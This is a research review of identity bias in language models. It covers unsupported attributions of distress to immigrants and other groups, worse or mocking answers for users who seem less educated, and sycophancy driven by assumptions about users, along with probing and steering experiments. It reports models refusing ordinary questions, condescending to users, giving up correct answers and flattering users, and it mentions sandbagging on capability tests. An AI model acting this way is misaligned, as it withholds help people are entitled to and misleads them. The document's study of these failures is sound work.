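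The students wrote about the refugee more warmly, and only the other patient came across as difficult. But when they gave the pain a psychological cause, they always attributed the refugee's pain to flight and migration and the other patient's to stress at work, school or university. The refugee received a diagnosis roughly 50% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the other patient. Bauer and colleagues regretted not giving the other patient a neutral attribute, such as a hobby, because any added detail might have changed the stories. The later experiment adds this control with its student and teacher versions.

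The main argument that such explanations do harm is that a fact about a group doesn't show why a particular member is unhappy. Stigma and discrimination do contribute to poor mental health in marginalized groups, and Goel and colleagues don't dispute this. For example, suppose that immigration problems are the main cause of distress for 30 out of every 100 distressed immigrants, and that 24 of those 30, and none of the other 70, would mention such problems in a long post. Of the 76 people who don't mention them, only 6, or about 8%, have them as the main cause. A model that applied the group figure of 30% to someone who didn't mention immigration problems would overestimate the chance that these were the main cause.

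These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how openly people write. If shame or fear of the authorities kept 24 of the 30 from mentioning the problem, it would be the main cause for 24 of the 94 people who didn't mention it, or about 26%. A reply that stated as fact that the problem was the main cause would still usually be wrong.

A wrong explanation can also displace the right one, as when someone who needs help with the rent gets sympathy about immigration instead. Goel and colleagues add that a model that explains people's suffering for them is speaking on their behalf, and that feeling misunderstood can make people give up on a source of support. That would be most dangerous for someone with suicidal thoughts, who may need to keep talking long enough to be connected with help.

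Naming a likely source of stress can also show understanding, especially to someone who finds it hard to raise. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, a review of therapy research, reports that patients often feel their therapists miss what matters about their culture or identity. A model that never mentioned identity would make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues accept that an attribution the post doesn't support may still be true, that it could strengthen the writer's trust, and that finding one in a reply doesn't prove harm. They did not ask users to judge the replies.

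Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, asked six models for advice on everyday choices, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. Some of the 11 autistic people interviewed found this advice affirming, while others called it infantilizing or worried that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs. If people who share a diagnosis disagree this much, a model can't infer from the diagnosis alone which kind of reply a person wants.

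The experiment on distress shows that some models explain the same suffering differently when a marginalized identity is mentioned, even without evidence from the writer to support that explanation. How often this hurts people is unknown, but making the unsupported claim is still a fault because the model could have asked.

### Acknowledging, asking and asserting

Goel and colleagues distinguish three things a model can do with a stated identity. It can acknowledge the identity, for example by thanking the person for sharing it. It can explore whether the identity matters, for example by asking whether being an immigrant has made things harder. Or it can assert that the identity is a cause of the person's distress. Only the assertion requires evidence that the model doesn't have. They recommend that models express uncertainty, invite clarification and give more weight to the circumstances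 the person described than to generalizations about groups.

Therapists have developed similar advice. *A Conceptual Framework for Preparing Residents*, a curriculum for trainee psychiatrists, teaches "broaching," or deliberately raising racial, ethnic and cultural concerns that may be relevant to a patient's problem. In interviews about cultural humility, mental health providers described approaching clients with curiosity and asking questions instead of making assumptions based on how someone identifies. In both approaches, clinicians discuss identity with patients but let them decide what it explains.

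Questions can also be unfair if only some people are asked them. In *Microaggressions towards lesbian and transgender women* (2021), Anzani, Sacchi and Prunas played 135 Italian psychotherapists a recording of a woman describing problems related to panic. Only the first phrase varied, presenting her as heterosexual, lesbian or transgender. The therapists then rated how relevant various questions were, from 1 to 7. Questions about sexual identity, such as what discovering it had been like, averaged 3.3 for the heterosexual client, 4.1 for the lesbian client and 4.6 for the transgender client.

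Anzani and colleagues classed these questions as microaggressions, or subtle slights, because they linked the client's identity to her symptoms without good reason. That seems too strict for a gentle question in a long conversation. The therapists still considered questions about the symptoms more relevant for all three clients. But a model that asks about immigration in its first reply to a post about rent has already suggested a cause. Asking everyone an open question, such as whether anything else is making this harder, gives people room to mention their identity and singles no one out.

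### What the clinician's protocol changed

The protocol written with a clinician sharply reduced the attributions. Across all six models, the rate for marginalized identities fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal posts from Reddit and from 3.6% to 0.8% on SH-Detection. Models also gave crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies. The improvement varied by model and identity. Gemini's rate for immigrants on the Reddit posts dropped from 14.4% to 0.3%, but Qwen's rate for disabled writers fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, and MedGemma's rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

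The protocol requires a model to judge how serious the risk is and, in a crisis, to reply in under about 150 words. The model must validate the person's distress, direct them to emergency help and a trusted person, and ask whether they are safe. It must not give general advice or try to solve the person's problems. The protocol doesn't mention identity, and a model that follows it has little room to explain anyone's distress, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model has learned to reason better about identity.

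Goel and colleagues report that with this remedy, the models engaged less with identity in general, including in ways that might have helped. In a crisis, the protocol lists only general services, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, although some trans people might prefer a line dedicated to them. A short, uniform reply may be right when someone is in danger, but it would be less suitable for a lonely person who wants to talk, the situation in which attributions were most common.

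The experiment also didn't test how the protocol affects people who do connect an identity to their distress, because the researchers removed all such posts. A model that ignored identity altogether would therefore get a perfect score on attribution. A fuller test would include posts from people who say they lost a job for being trans, for example, and check that the model's responses take this seriously.

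### Should empathy vary by group?

The standard so far has been that a reply should stay the same when the stated identity is irrelevant. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) argue instead that background shapes emotional experience, so an empathetic model should take it into account. They asked whether models' adjustments match real differences between groups.

Each user description, or persona, combined one of eight cultural regions, one of four genders and one of six age bands. Any category could also be left blank, which gives 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 personas. The culture labels, such as "Protestant Europe," "Confucian" and "African-Islamic," came from a map that groups countries by shared values. Four models, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, received each persona along with 300 short accounts of emotional experiences from an international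 survey.

The researchers measured two things. For affective empathy, the model named the emotion in the account, and a word list converted its answer into intensities from 0 to 1 for anger, sadness and six other emotions. For cognitive empathy, the model wrote a reply, which the researchers scored with a framework called EPITOME. It gives 0 to 2 points each for emotional reaction (expressing warmth or concern), interpretation (showing an understanding of the person's experience) and exploration (asking about things the person hasn't mentioned). The effect of an attribute is an average over all the accounts:

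effect = average of (score with the attribute − score without it)

They calculated this for each attribute alone and again with the other attributes present, because real people have an age, a gender and a culture all at once.

The Confucian label had the most consistent effect. When it was the only attribute added, it lowered exploration in all four models, by 0.23 to 0.84 points, and lowered emotional reaction by 0.10 to 0.56. With other attributes present, exploration still fell by 0.42 to 0.51. Effects on the emotions the models inferred were much smaller and less stable. For example, Llama inferred slightly less anger from accounts by men when gender was the only attribute, but slightly more when other attributes were included.

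These results depend on the models' ability to name emotions, which was weak. Their answers matched the writer's own label only 13% to 19% of the time, while picking at random from the survey's seven emotions would score about 14%. The comparison slightly understates the models' ability, because they could answer with any word and got no credit for a near-synonym. Even so, shifts of a few hundredths in anger mean little when the readings are this unreliable. The changes in exploration are better evidence because they come from the replies and are much larger.

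Malik and colleagues compared the shifts with psychological research and the Gallup World Poll, and found a loose match overall. By this standard, a shift can be a success if it reflects a real difference between groups. Llama assigned weaker emotions to older personas, which fits research finding that older adults are less expressive. But most models read less anger into accounts from Confucian personas, even though the poll's anger score for that region was the same as for Catholic Europe and higher than for Protestant Europe.

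A standard of identical treatment, which would count all these shifts as errors, may be too simple because the same words can express different amounts of anger in different cultures. A standard of matching group averages has a more serious flaw, because an average can't reveal what one person feels. In one account, someone was angry at a brother for breaking a bike, and the researchers hid the word "angry." A model filled the gap with "angry" when given an English-speaking persona and "upset" when given a Confucian one. The researchers could check these answers against the writer's own word, which is a better standard than any regional average.

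Malik and colleagues leave open whether empathy should be the same for everyone. It seems reasonable for warmth to vary, since some people find effusive sympathy intrusive, but stated preferences are a safer guide than nationality. A drop in exploration is much harder to defend, because asking questions lets a model check whether its assumptions fit. Llama's replies to Confucian personas also used the words "filial" and "piety" unusually often, so the model asked fewer questions and relied more on a stereotype of the culture.

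These results show how models respond when told to consider identity, because the prompts asked for answers based on the user's "description and identity." The personas were also stilted, as in "I am a 0-17 age category." Neither prompt in the distress experiment mentioned identity, so the models introduced it without being told to.

### What the scores miss

Common safety measures would have missed most of the unsupported explanations. A reply can engage with the writer, recognize the danger and give a helpline number while getting the cause of the distress wrong. Goel and colleagues also scored the replies with RubRIX, a list of 29 risks in mental health support that has a section on bias and stigma. The share of replies with at least one risk differed by at most 2.4 points between marginalized and majority identities, except for Gemini on SH-Detection, where it was 14% against 11% and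 the gap in attribution was 8.4 points.

Empathy scores could reward replies that explain distress by a person's identity. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME and calculates a total score by adding its three parts, which are emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration. A reply that attributes a Black writer's loneliness to the expectation that Black people be strong offers an interpretation, so it could earn points whether or not it is true. Nobody has tested how often this happens. In the persona experiment, the African-Islamic label raised Gemini's interpretation score by 0.25 and lowered both emotional reaction and exploration by 0.20. The scores don't show whether those replies were more perceptive or only more presumptuous.

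This complicates comparisons with older research. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's replies generally showed less empathy towards Black posters than towards posters whose race was unclear. If a newer model closed that gap by adding remarks about race, its score would improve even if it understood the person less well.

The attribution rates also depend on the accuracy of the AI judge. One of the researchers checked 50 of its labels, confirming 24 of the 25 attributions it had flagged and finding none in 25 replies it had left unflagged. This is good evidence that most flagged replies contain an attribution, but weaker evidence that the judge detects them all, since finding none in 25 is consistent with attributions in up to about 11% of unflagged replies. The judge left about 98% of replies to marginalized writers on the Reddit posts unflagged, so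 missed attributions in just 2% of those would roughly double the overall rate. The gap between groups could also be wrong if the judge detects familiar stereotypes about immigrants more readily than subtle claims about Christians.

The judge also flagged 1.7% of Gemini's replies to suicidal Reddit posts with no added identity. Some of these may be mistakes by the judge, and in others Gemini may have guessed at an identity. The rate for marginalized identities is 2.9 points above this baseline, a smaller difference than the 4.1-point gap between marginalized and majority identities. Mistakes by the judge are a less plausible explanation for the much higher rate for immigrants.

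A study that used human coders instead of an AI judge found a similar pattern. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) put 50 real mental health questions to ChatGPT 5.3, asking each one with a straight identity, an LGBTQIA+ identity and no stated identity. ChatGPT mentioned the identity in 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ cases and 2 of the 50 straight ones. The coders judged the focus on identity unnecessary in 9 of the LGBTQIA+ cases and none of the straight ones. For instance, when a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, the reply brought up social pressures on gay men. ChatGPT never refused to answer, and its practical advice was broadly similar in all three versions.

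Those counts aren't comparable with the attribution rates, because the coders marked a case if the behavior appeared in any of three runs. The wording wasn't perfectly matched either, as one example paired "I identify as straight" with "I am a lesbian." Still, people who read the replies also found that they offered similar help but explained the distress differently.

In both experiments, users stated their identity in a single opening sentence, which is not how it usually comes up in conversation. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared explicit statements with names and chat histories and found that explicit statements were the main source of differences between groups. The attribution rates may therefore be lower when a model can only guess a user's identity from a name or earlier messages.

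## Worse answers for users who seem less educated

A chat system has to judge what its user already knows to explain something at the right level, and it may rely on how educated the user seems. In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave language models profiles of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users, along with questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that the models were less accurate for the uneducated users. Researchers called this sandbagging, meaning that a model gives worse answers or endorses more misconceptions when the user seems less educated. The word now more often refers to a model deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities.

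Perez and colleagues didn't report how the models performed without a user profile, and those models weren't publicly available. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) reported that baseline and tested publicly available models: 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

### Biographies before exam questions

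The researchers put a short first-person biography before each of 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. One biography belonged to Jimmy from small-town Texas, who fixes old cars and "didn't get much schoolin'." Others introduced Alexei, from a Russian village, and Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist. The instructions told the models to pick one of the answer choices and didn't mention the biography. Refusals counted as wrong answers.

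All three models scored lower on TruthfulQA for the less educated users than when they were given no biography. But Jimmy and Dr. Williams differ in dialect, hobbies and social class as well as schooling. So the researchers wrote matched biographies for an American and an Iranian, keeping the hobbies identical and the language very similar, and changing only the level of education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in this matched test.

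| Model and test | No biography | Educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated American | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
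| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

The largest drop in the study was in Claude's SciQ score, which was 26 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than with no biography. GPT-4's scores barely changed, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Llama scored higher on TruthfulQA with a biography than without one, and highest for the less educated Iranian user. So less schooling did not consistently lead to worse answers across these three models.

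GPT-4's SciQ score did fall to between 93.1% and 94.1% with six other biographies of less educated people from the United States, Iran and China. That is a drop of only 2 or 3 points, but it means GPT-4 failed at least 50% more questions than it did with no biography.

The exact size of Claude's drop is less certain than it appears in the table, because each column is based on a single biography. For two other less educated Iranians, a man and a woman, Claude scored about 80% on SciQ, which is still a large drop but 10 points smaller than the one in the table.

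### How traits compound

Claude's scores fell far more for the less educated Iranian user than the separate effects of schooling and origin would predict. Compared with the educated American user, less schooling alone lowered Claude's SciQ score by 2.4 points, while Iranian origin alone raised it by 0.7. If these effects simply added up, Claude would have scored about 92.4% for the less educated Iranian. It scored 69.3%, about 23 points lower. On TruthfulQA, the shortfall was about 9 points.

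Refusals followed the same pattern. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, most of whom also wrote imperfect English, compared with 3.8% from educated foreigners, 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% of questions with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions in every group.

A threshold could produce this result. Suppose a model initially estimates a 10% chance that a user won't understand a technical answer, and declines to give one when the chance exceeds 50%. If little schooling and foreign origin each multiply the odds by four, either trait alone raises the chance to 31%, and the user still gets an answer. Both together multiply the odds by 16 and raise the chance to 64%, so the model refuses only users with both traits. The numbers are invented, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test for a threshold, but the example shows why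 studying one trait at a time can miss most of the harm.

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 20B, to explain mathematics and science problems to students from India and the United States. The student profiles combined traits such as income, caste or race, type of college and disability. The effects of these traits compounded. The reading level of the explanations differed by up to 2.55 school grades between the most and least privileged profiles, more than any single trait would predict. Even among students at India's elite engineering institutes, those with low incomes or from oppressed castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler.

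The prompts in that experiment were requests for an explanation suited to the student, so some adaptation was to be expected. But income and caste are weak evidence of whether a student at an elite engineering institute can follow a proof.

### Refusals and mockery

In the refusals that the researchers read, Claude used condescending, patronizing or mocking language towards less educated users 43.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. The 43.7% is the study's most widely quoted figure, and according to MIT News' *Study*, it is a share of those refusals, not of all replies. If the rate was similar in every group of less educated users, such language appeared in roughly 5% of all replies to less educated foreigners and 1% of those to less educated Americans.

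Some of these replies were crude. When asked what a monkey would learn in a human household, Claude began, "I tink da monkey gonna learn." Not all of the published examples are refusals. One correctly answers Alexei, "Bar graph is right answer." The distinction between refusing and answering in a mocking voice may therefore not have been entirely clear.

Other refusals were polite but withheld ordinary knowledge. Claude wouldn't tell some less educated users from Iran or Russia when ovulation usually occurs or what process powers a nuclear plant, though it answered both questions correctly for everyone else. When asked about ovulation, it suggested talking about the user's interests instead, such as fishing and folk music.

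### Adaptation, imitation or distraction

The scores don't show why the answers got worse. The model may infer that the user knows little and adapt its answer. It may imitate text in which people who sound like the user get or give poor answers. Or any biography may distract the model from the question.

The educated biographies are a control for distraction. They lowered Claude's SciQ score by at most 1.5 points in the matched test, so distraction explains very little of its 26-point loss. Distraction could explain much more of Llama's results, because Llama's SciQ score fell by 21 points for the educated American, more than for the less educated one. Yet six biographies adapted from those of real PhD students didn't lower Llama's SciQ score at all, so the wording of the matched biographies may have caused the drop. An equally long passage that described no particular person would have been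 a useful further control.

Imitation is a plausible explanation because language models learn from text in which, according to *AI Deception*, badly written questions may get worse answers. Some of the replies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues published look like imitation of the user. When Alexei asked about investing, Claude answered as if it were a fellow villager, saying, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The language of the matched biographies was so similar that dialect alone is unlikely to have caused the education gap. Imitation is still possible, because a model could start playing an unschooled character just from reading that the user left school early.

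The best evidence for adaptation is that Claude sometimes cited the user's background when refusing to answer. One refusal described the question's terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged this by rewarding models for withholding answers that could mislead someone. They also suggest that raters with little expertise may have preferred answers that confirmed their own mistakes, which would teach a model to be sycophantic towards people who seem uneducated. Consistent with this, GPT-4 and Llama lost accuracy for less educated users mainly on the TruthfulQA questions designed to make models answer wrongly. But sycophancy doesn't explain the errors on SciQ well, because personal details such as a fondness for fishing don't indicate what a user believes about topics such as bar graphs.

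The study didn't measure what the models inferred about a user's knowledge, so it can't distinguish adaptation from imitation. A forum post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, tests this more directly. It uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, to find where Llama-2-13B represents a user's education, and then pushes that internal estimate up or down. In each of 1,000 conversations, the model had solved a school math problem correctly, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer.

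Llama normally gave in 62% of the time, compared with 97% when pushed towards "educated" and 39% when pushed towards "uneducated." An equally strong push in a random direction had no effect. When the model was wrong and the user right, it normally accepted the correction 86% of the time, compared with 99.5% for "educated" users and 64% for "uneducated" ones.

An inferred level of education can therefore change what a model does, though not in the way sandbagging would predict. Llama gave in to the "educated" user almost regardless of who was right. It gave in less often to the "uneducated" user, which better protected that user from their own mistakes but made it harder for them to correct Llama's. This evidence comes from one old model on one task, and the task involved disagreements, whereas Alexei and Jimmy only asked questions.

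### Simplifying and withholding

An answer can change with the user's education without being worse. *ELI-Why* (2025) treats fitting explanations to elementary, high-school and graduate backgrounds as part of good teaching. The difficulty is telling when a simpler answer has lost something the user needs. Take the SciQ question about which radioactive process nuclear power plants and one type of bomb both use. Here are three invented answers:

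- "Nuclear fission. A uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and further neutrons that can sustain a chain reaction."
- "Nuclear fission. The center of a large atom splits in two. This gives off energy and tiny particles that can split more atoms."
- "Power plants get energy from special materials, a bit like burning coal but much stronger. It's a technical subject, so don't worry about the details!"

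The answer about a large atom splitting in two simplifies well. It leaves out the isotope and the word "neutron" but keeps the name of the process, how it works and why it continues. The answer about burning coal is just as easy to read, and friendlier, but it omits what the user asked for. Someone who received it would fail the exam question, would have no term to look up and might think that reactors burn their fuel.

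Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, propose a "factual floor" for medical answers, a set of core facts that every user should get when they are relevant. Tone, vocabulary and detail can still vary. The floor can depend on the user when the medical advice does. For example, US guidance doesn't recommend that minors use prescription drugs to quit smoking. A model can follow that guidance and still tell a 16-year-old that the drugs exist and why they aren't the usual choice at that age.

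What belongs in the floor also depends on the request. In an example from *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which economists use to price stock options. With no earlier conversation, the model derived it in full. When the request followed a question about setting up a screen reader for blind users, the model compared options to insurance and included no equations. The reading level fell only from grade 14.2 to 11.8, but the density of mathematical notation fell by a factor of about 40, so readability scores would miss most of what this user lost. They also can't show whether the simpler explanations in Gupta's experiment left anything out.

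Even good simplification can annoy someone who didn't want it. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) evaluates how well models can produce versions at different levels of complexity for the user to choose from. The model then doesn't have to guess the right level from the user's biography, but this works only if every version meets a minimum standard of factual accuracy.

### What newer models do

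No published study appears to have rerun the full biography test on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they would show a drop similar to Claude 3 Opus's 26 points. TruthfulQA would also be a weak test of them. In *KatotohananQA* (2025), the models tested averaged about 95% on TruthfulQA's English questions, leaving few where a biography might make the difference between a right and a wrong answer. A current model could score well on TruthfulQA and still treat users differently on harder questions.

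Yousefi and colleagues ran the closest test on recent commercial models. In April and May 2026, they asked six models about quitting smoking, writing as 12 invented users, including an office manager with no medical background and a lung specialist. They counted how many of seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and prescription drugs, each answer contained. In five of the six models, self-described experts got fewer kinds of fact than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 2.7 for experts and 4.2 for novices. The exception, GPT-5.5, gave experts slightly more.

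This is the reverse of sandbagging, and it may be reasonable to skip the basics for a lung specialist. But all six models used phrases such as "talk to your doctor" more often with novices. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 69% with novices and 26% with experts, and those for GPT-5.5 were 14% and 3%. The software counted these phrases even when the answer also gave full information, so the figures don't show that novices got a referral instead of an answer.

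The invented users also differed in occupation and smoking history, and someone who knows little about medicine may be highly educated. The study therefore shows that current models adapt to apparent expertise, but it doesn't show how they treat people with little schooling.

An instruction to respect the factual floor cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap in referrals from 43 points to 3. The instruction worked less well on other models, and Grok 4.3 gave fewer facts overall than it did without the instruction. A developer would have to test such an instruction on each model.

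Upadhyay and colleagues tested five open models on 500 questions and 26 ways of mentioning a disability, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." Their index of lost content averaged 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this overstates the evidence for harm because the index compares single answers and can't fall below zero. If two runs of the same prompt have notation densities of 8 and 6, comparing them in one order gives a loss of 25%, while the other order gives zero instead of a gain, so the average loss is positive even though nothing about the user changed.

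The fall in reading level, which averaged 0.86 of a grade, is firmer evidence because the level could have risen instead. Even so, many of the disclosures came in an earlier message that the comparison answers lacked, so distraction from that message could account for some of the fall. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but only on prompts chosen because the open models did badly on them. Those results can show that the problem occurs in commercial models, but not how often.

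Less educated people can also benefit greatly from an AI assistant even if it gives them worse answers than it gives others. In the randomized experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), more educated participants without AI scored about half a standard deviation higher than less educated ones on the content of their work. Among participants with an AI assistant, the gap was only 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment compared having an assistant with having none, so it can't show whether less educated users would have gained even more from an assistant that ignored their education.

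### A biography is a stronger signal than a user's own writing

People rarely introduce themselves before asking a model a question. A biography gives the model a user's schooling, origin and hobbies all at once, and GPT-4 wrote many of these biographies in response to requests for someone "very uneducated." Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the results are caricatures. They argue that the closest real equivalent is a model's stored memories about a user, although stored profiles can also reduce accuracy for other reasons.

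Stated traits and writing style can also have different effects. In the dialect experiment by Haq and Saldías, a follow-up to this study, refusals rose when prompts stated a Black identity but not when they used dialect. Answers to the dialect prompts were slightly closer to the reference text than answers to the standard English ones. Tests that give the model a user's biography could therefore exaggerate the effect on people who never describe themselves.

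But style does affect answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chat systems, mostly for help with writing, into English at different levels of fluency. Then 34 open models answered them without any biography of the user. For each step up a four-step scale on features such as spelling and vocabulary, answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of 5. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher, so several weaknesses in a user's English could together lower answer quality as much as switching to a much smaller model.

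The answers didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to mirror poor organization and limited vocabulary, which fits a mild form of imitation. Another, simpler explanation is that unclear requests are harder to answer well, whoever writes them, in which case fluency would be a proxy for clarity. When requests were matched for meaning, better grammar even went with slightly worse answers. The scores come from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.55), so the smallest effects are uncertain.

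Style affects accuracy even when the writing has no errors. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), models' accuracy varied when questions were reworded in the styles of different invented people, all in correct American English. On two reading tests, it varied with the invented writer's education and native language. Models may also draw conclusions about the writer from style alone. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that several frontier models treated the register of a passage as evidence of who wrote it, and misjudged the author's age as a result.

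Distraction and apparent expertise can both affect results on the same task. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested nine agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Compared with the original requests, scores fell for every type of user, by 0.185 for experts and 0.287 for seniors. Only the difference of about 0.10 could be a gap between groups, and seniors' requests may have been vaguer. In real conversation histories, readability predicts how models answer high-stakes questions, but research summarized in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that it explains only a small part of the variation.

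## Assuming that a user wants reassurance

Someone who asks "Did I do the right thing?" may want an honest opinion or may want comfort, and a chat system has to guess which. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) proposed that language models too often assume that users want comfort. They studied social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's conduct or point of view instead of assessing it honestly. If a model assumes that some groups need comfort more than others, it may give those groups less honest advice. No published experiment appears to have tested this whole argument, but several have tested parts of it.

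### Asking models what they assume

Cheng and colleagues used six sets of prompts. Three invite sycophancy: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 800 messages about conflicts with other people, and 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 posts. The other three sets are trivia questions, some of which include the user's own guess; questions that rest on a false belief about cancer; and, for comparison, ordinary conversations with chat systems.

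Each model first had to describe its three most likely "mental models" of the user and then reply. One user routinely parked in spaces reserved for groups such as expectant mothers and asked whether this was a big deal. GPT-4o assigned a 50% probability that the user was annoyed by needless restrictions, 30% that they wanted justification, and 20% that they were rebelling against rules. About 26% of the descriptions for the three social sets contained the word "validation," compared with 2% for the ordinary conversations.

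The models also scored nine assumptions about each user from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues expected six of these to increase sycophancy, including that the user seeks validation, seeks emotional support or is right. They expected the other three, that the user seeks information, practical help or objectivity, to reduce it. The average score for validation-seeking was 0.73 on the r/AmItheAsshole posts and 0.21 on the ordinary conversations. When three people rated a sample of 90 prompts, the largest models' scores roughly matched theirs, at about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

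An AI judge then rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy: validation (affirming the user's feelings), indirectness (offering suggestions instead of clear statements), and framing (accepting the user's premise without challenge). The assumption that a user wanted emotional support correlated with validation at 0.62, and the assumption that the user was right correlated with framing at 0.47.

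These correlations don't show that the assumptions caused the replies, because an upset message could produce both a high score for emotional need and a sympathetic answer. Asking for the assumptions also made some later replies more sycophantic, so the method can change the behavior it is meant to explain.

### Changing the assumption inside the model

To test for a causal link, the researchers altered the internal activity of two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes to predict an assumption score from a model's activity as it read a prompt. The scores came from GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and the Llama models themselves. Each probe identifies a direction in the model's activity along which the predicted score rises. The researchers added a multiple of that direction while the model wrote its reply, a technique called steering:

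steered activity = original activity + α × direction

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. The table shows the rank correlation between α and each kind of sycophancy, as a range across the seven probes for each assumption. A correlation of 1 means that sycophancy rose at least slightly with every increase in α.

| Assumption strengthened | Expected effect | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
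|---|---|---|---|---|
| User seeks emotional support | More sycophancy | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 | −0.75 to 0.75 |
| User is right | More sycophancy | −0.58 to 1.00 | −0.86 to 0.64 | 0.00 to 0.93 |
| User seeks information and guidance | Less sycophancy | −1.00 to −0.79 | −1.00 to 1.00 | −1.00 to −0.57 |
| User seeks objectivity | Less sycophancy | −0.75 to 0.00 | 0.64 to 1.00 | −0.75 to 0.75 |

The assumption that a user needs emotional support had the most consistent effect, increasing validation with all seven probes. But under its instructions, the judge counts phrases such as "I am sorry to hear this" as validation, so a higher score may mean only a kinder tone. Framing, or accepting the user's premise, is a better measure of content, because a model that accepts a mistaken premise leaves the mistake uncorrected. Assuming emotional need had no consistent effect on framing, while assuming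 interest in information reduced it slightly.

People may also find it hard to separate kindness from flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which introduced a questionnaire for rating chatbots, found that ratings of sycophancy correlated with ratings of empathy. A study that relies on such ratings could count a warm but honest reply as sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues expected a model to be blunter if it assumed that the user wanted an objective view, but its replies became more indirect. They suggest that weakening this assumption makes replies more opinionated and therefore more direct. A reply that weighs both sides may also score as indirect because it never reaches a verdict. Strengthening the assumption made models more likely to give in to a user's wrong answer on trivia questions and worse at correcting false beliefs on the cancer questions, though these effects were small.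 Making a model assume that everyone wants objectivity is therefore not a reliable way to reduce sycophancy.

After seeing this result, the researchers left objectivity out of the group of assumptions expected to reduce sycophancy. Their finding that strengthening this group reduces validation therefore applies only to the other two assumptions, and it is less convincing than if they had excluded objectivity in advance.

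Steering did little damage to the quality of replies, as scored by a separate reward model. The score fell by at most about 10% over the range tested, compared with more than 50% when the researchers steered along directions trained to detect sycophancy itself. This makes it more plausible that the probes found something that precedes sycophancy in the model's processing. It doesn't prove that the probes detect an assumption about the user, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have picked up features of the user's language.

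### When the stated assumption doesn't explain the reply

If a probe direction represents an assumption, steering along it should also change how the model answers questions about that assumption. Steering did this reliably for only 17 of 27 probes on the larger Llama model and 15 of 36 on the smaller one. For the rest, either the direction represents something else or the model's answers don't reflect its internal state.

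*Social Priors* gives a clearer example of a stated assumption that had no apparent effect on the reply. The researchers trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on matched sets of about 12,000 invented documents, such as news articles and policy briefs. The sets described the same uses of AI but gave the users different motives. One set portrayed the users as mostly helping others. Another, the antisocial set, portrayed them as mostly exploiting others.

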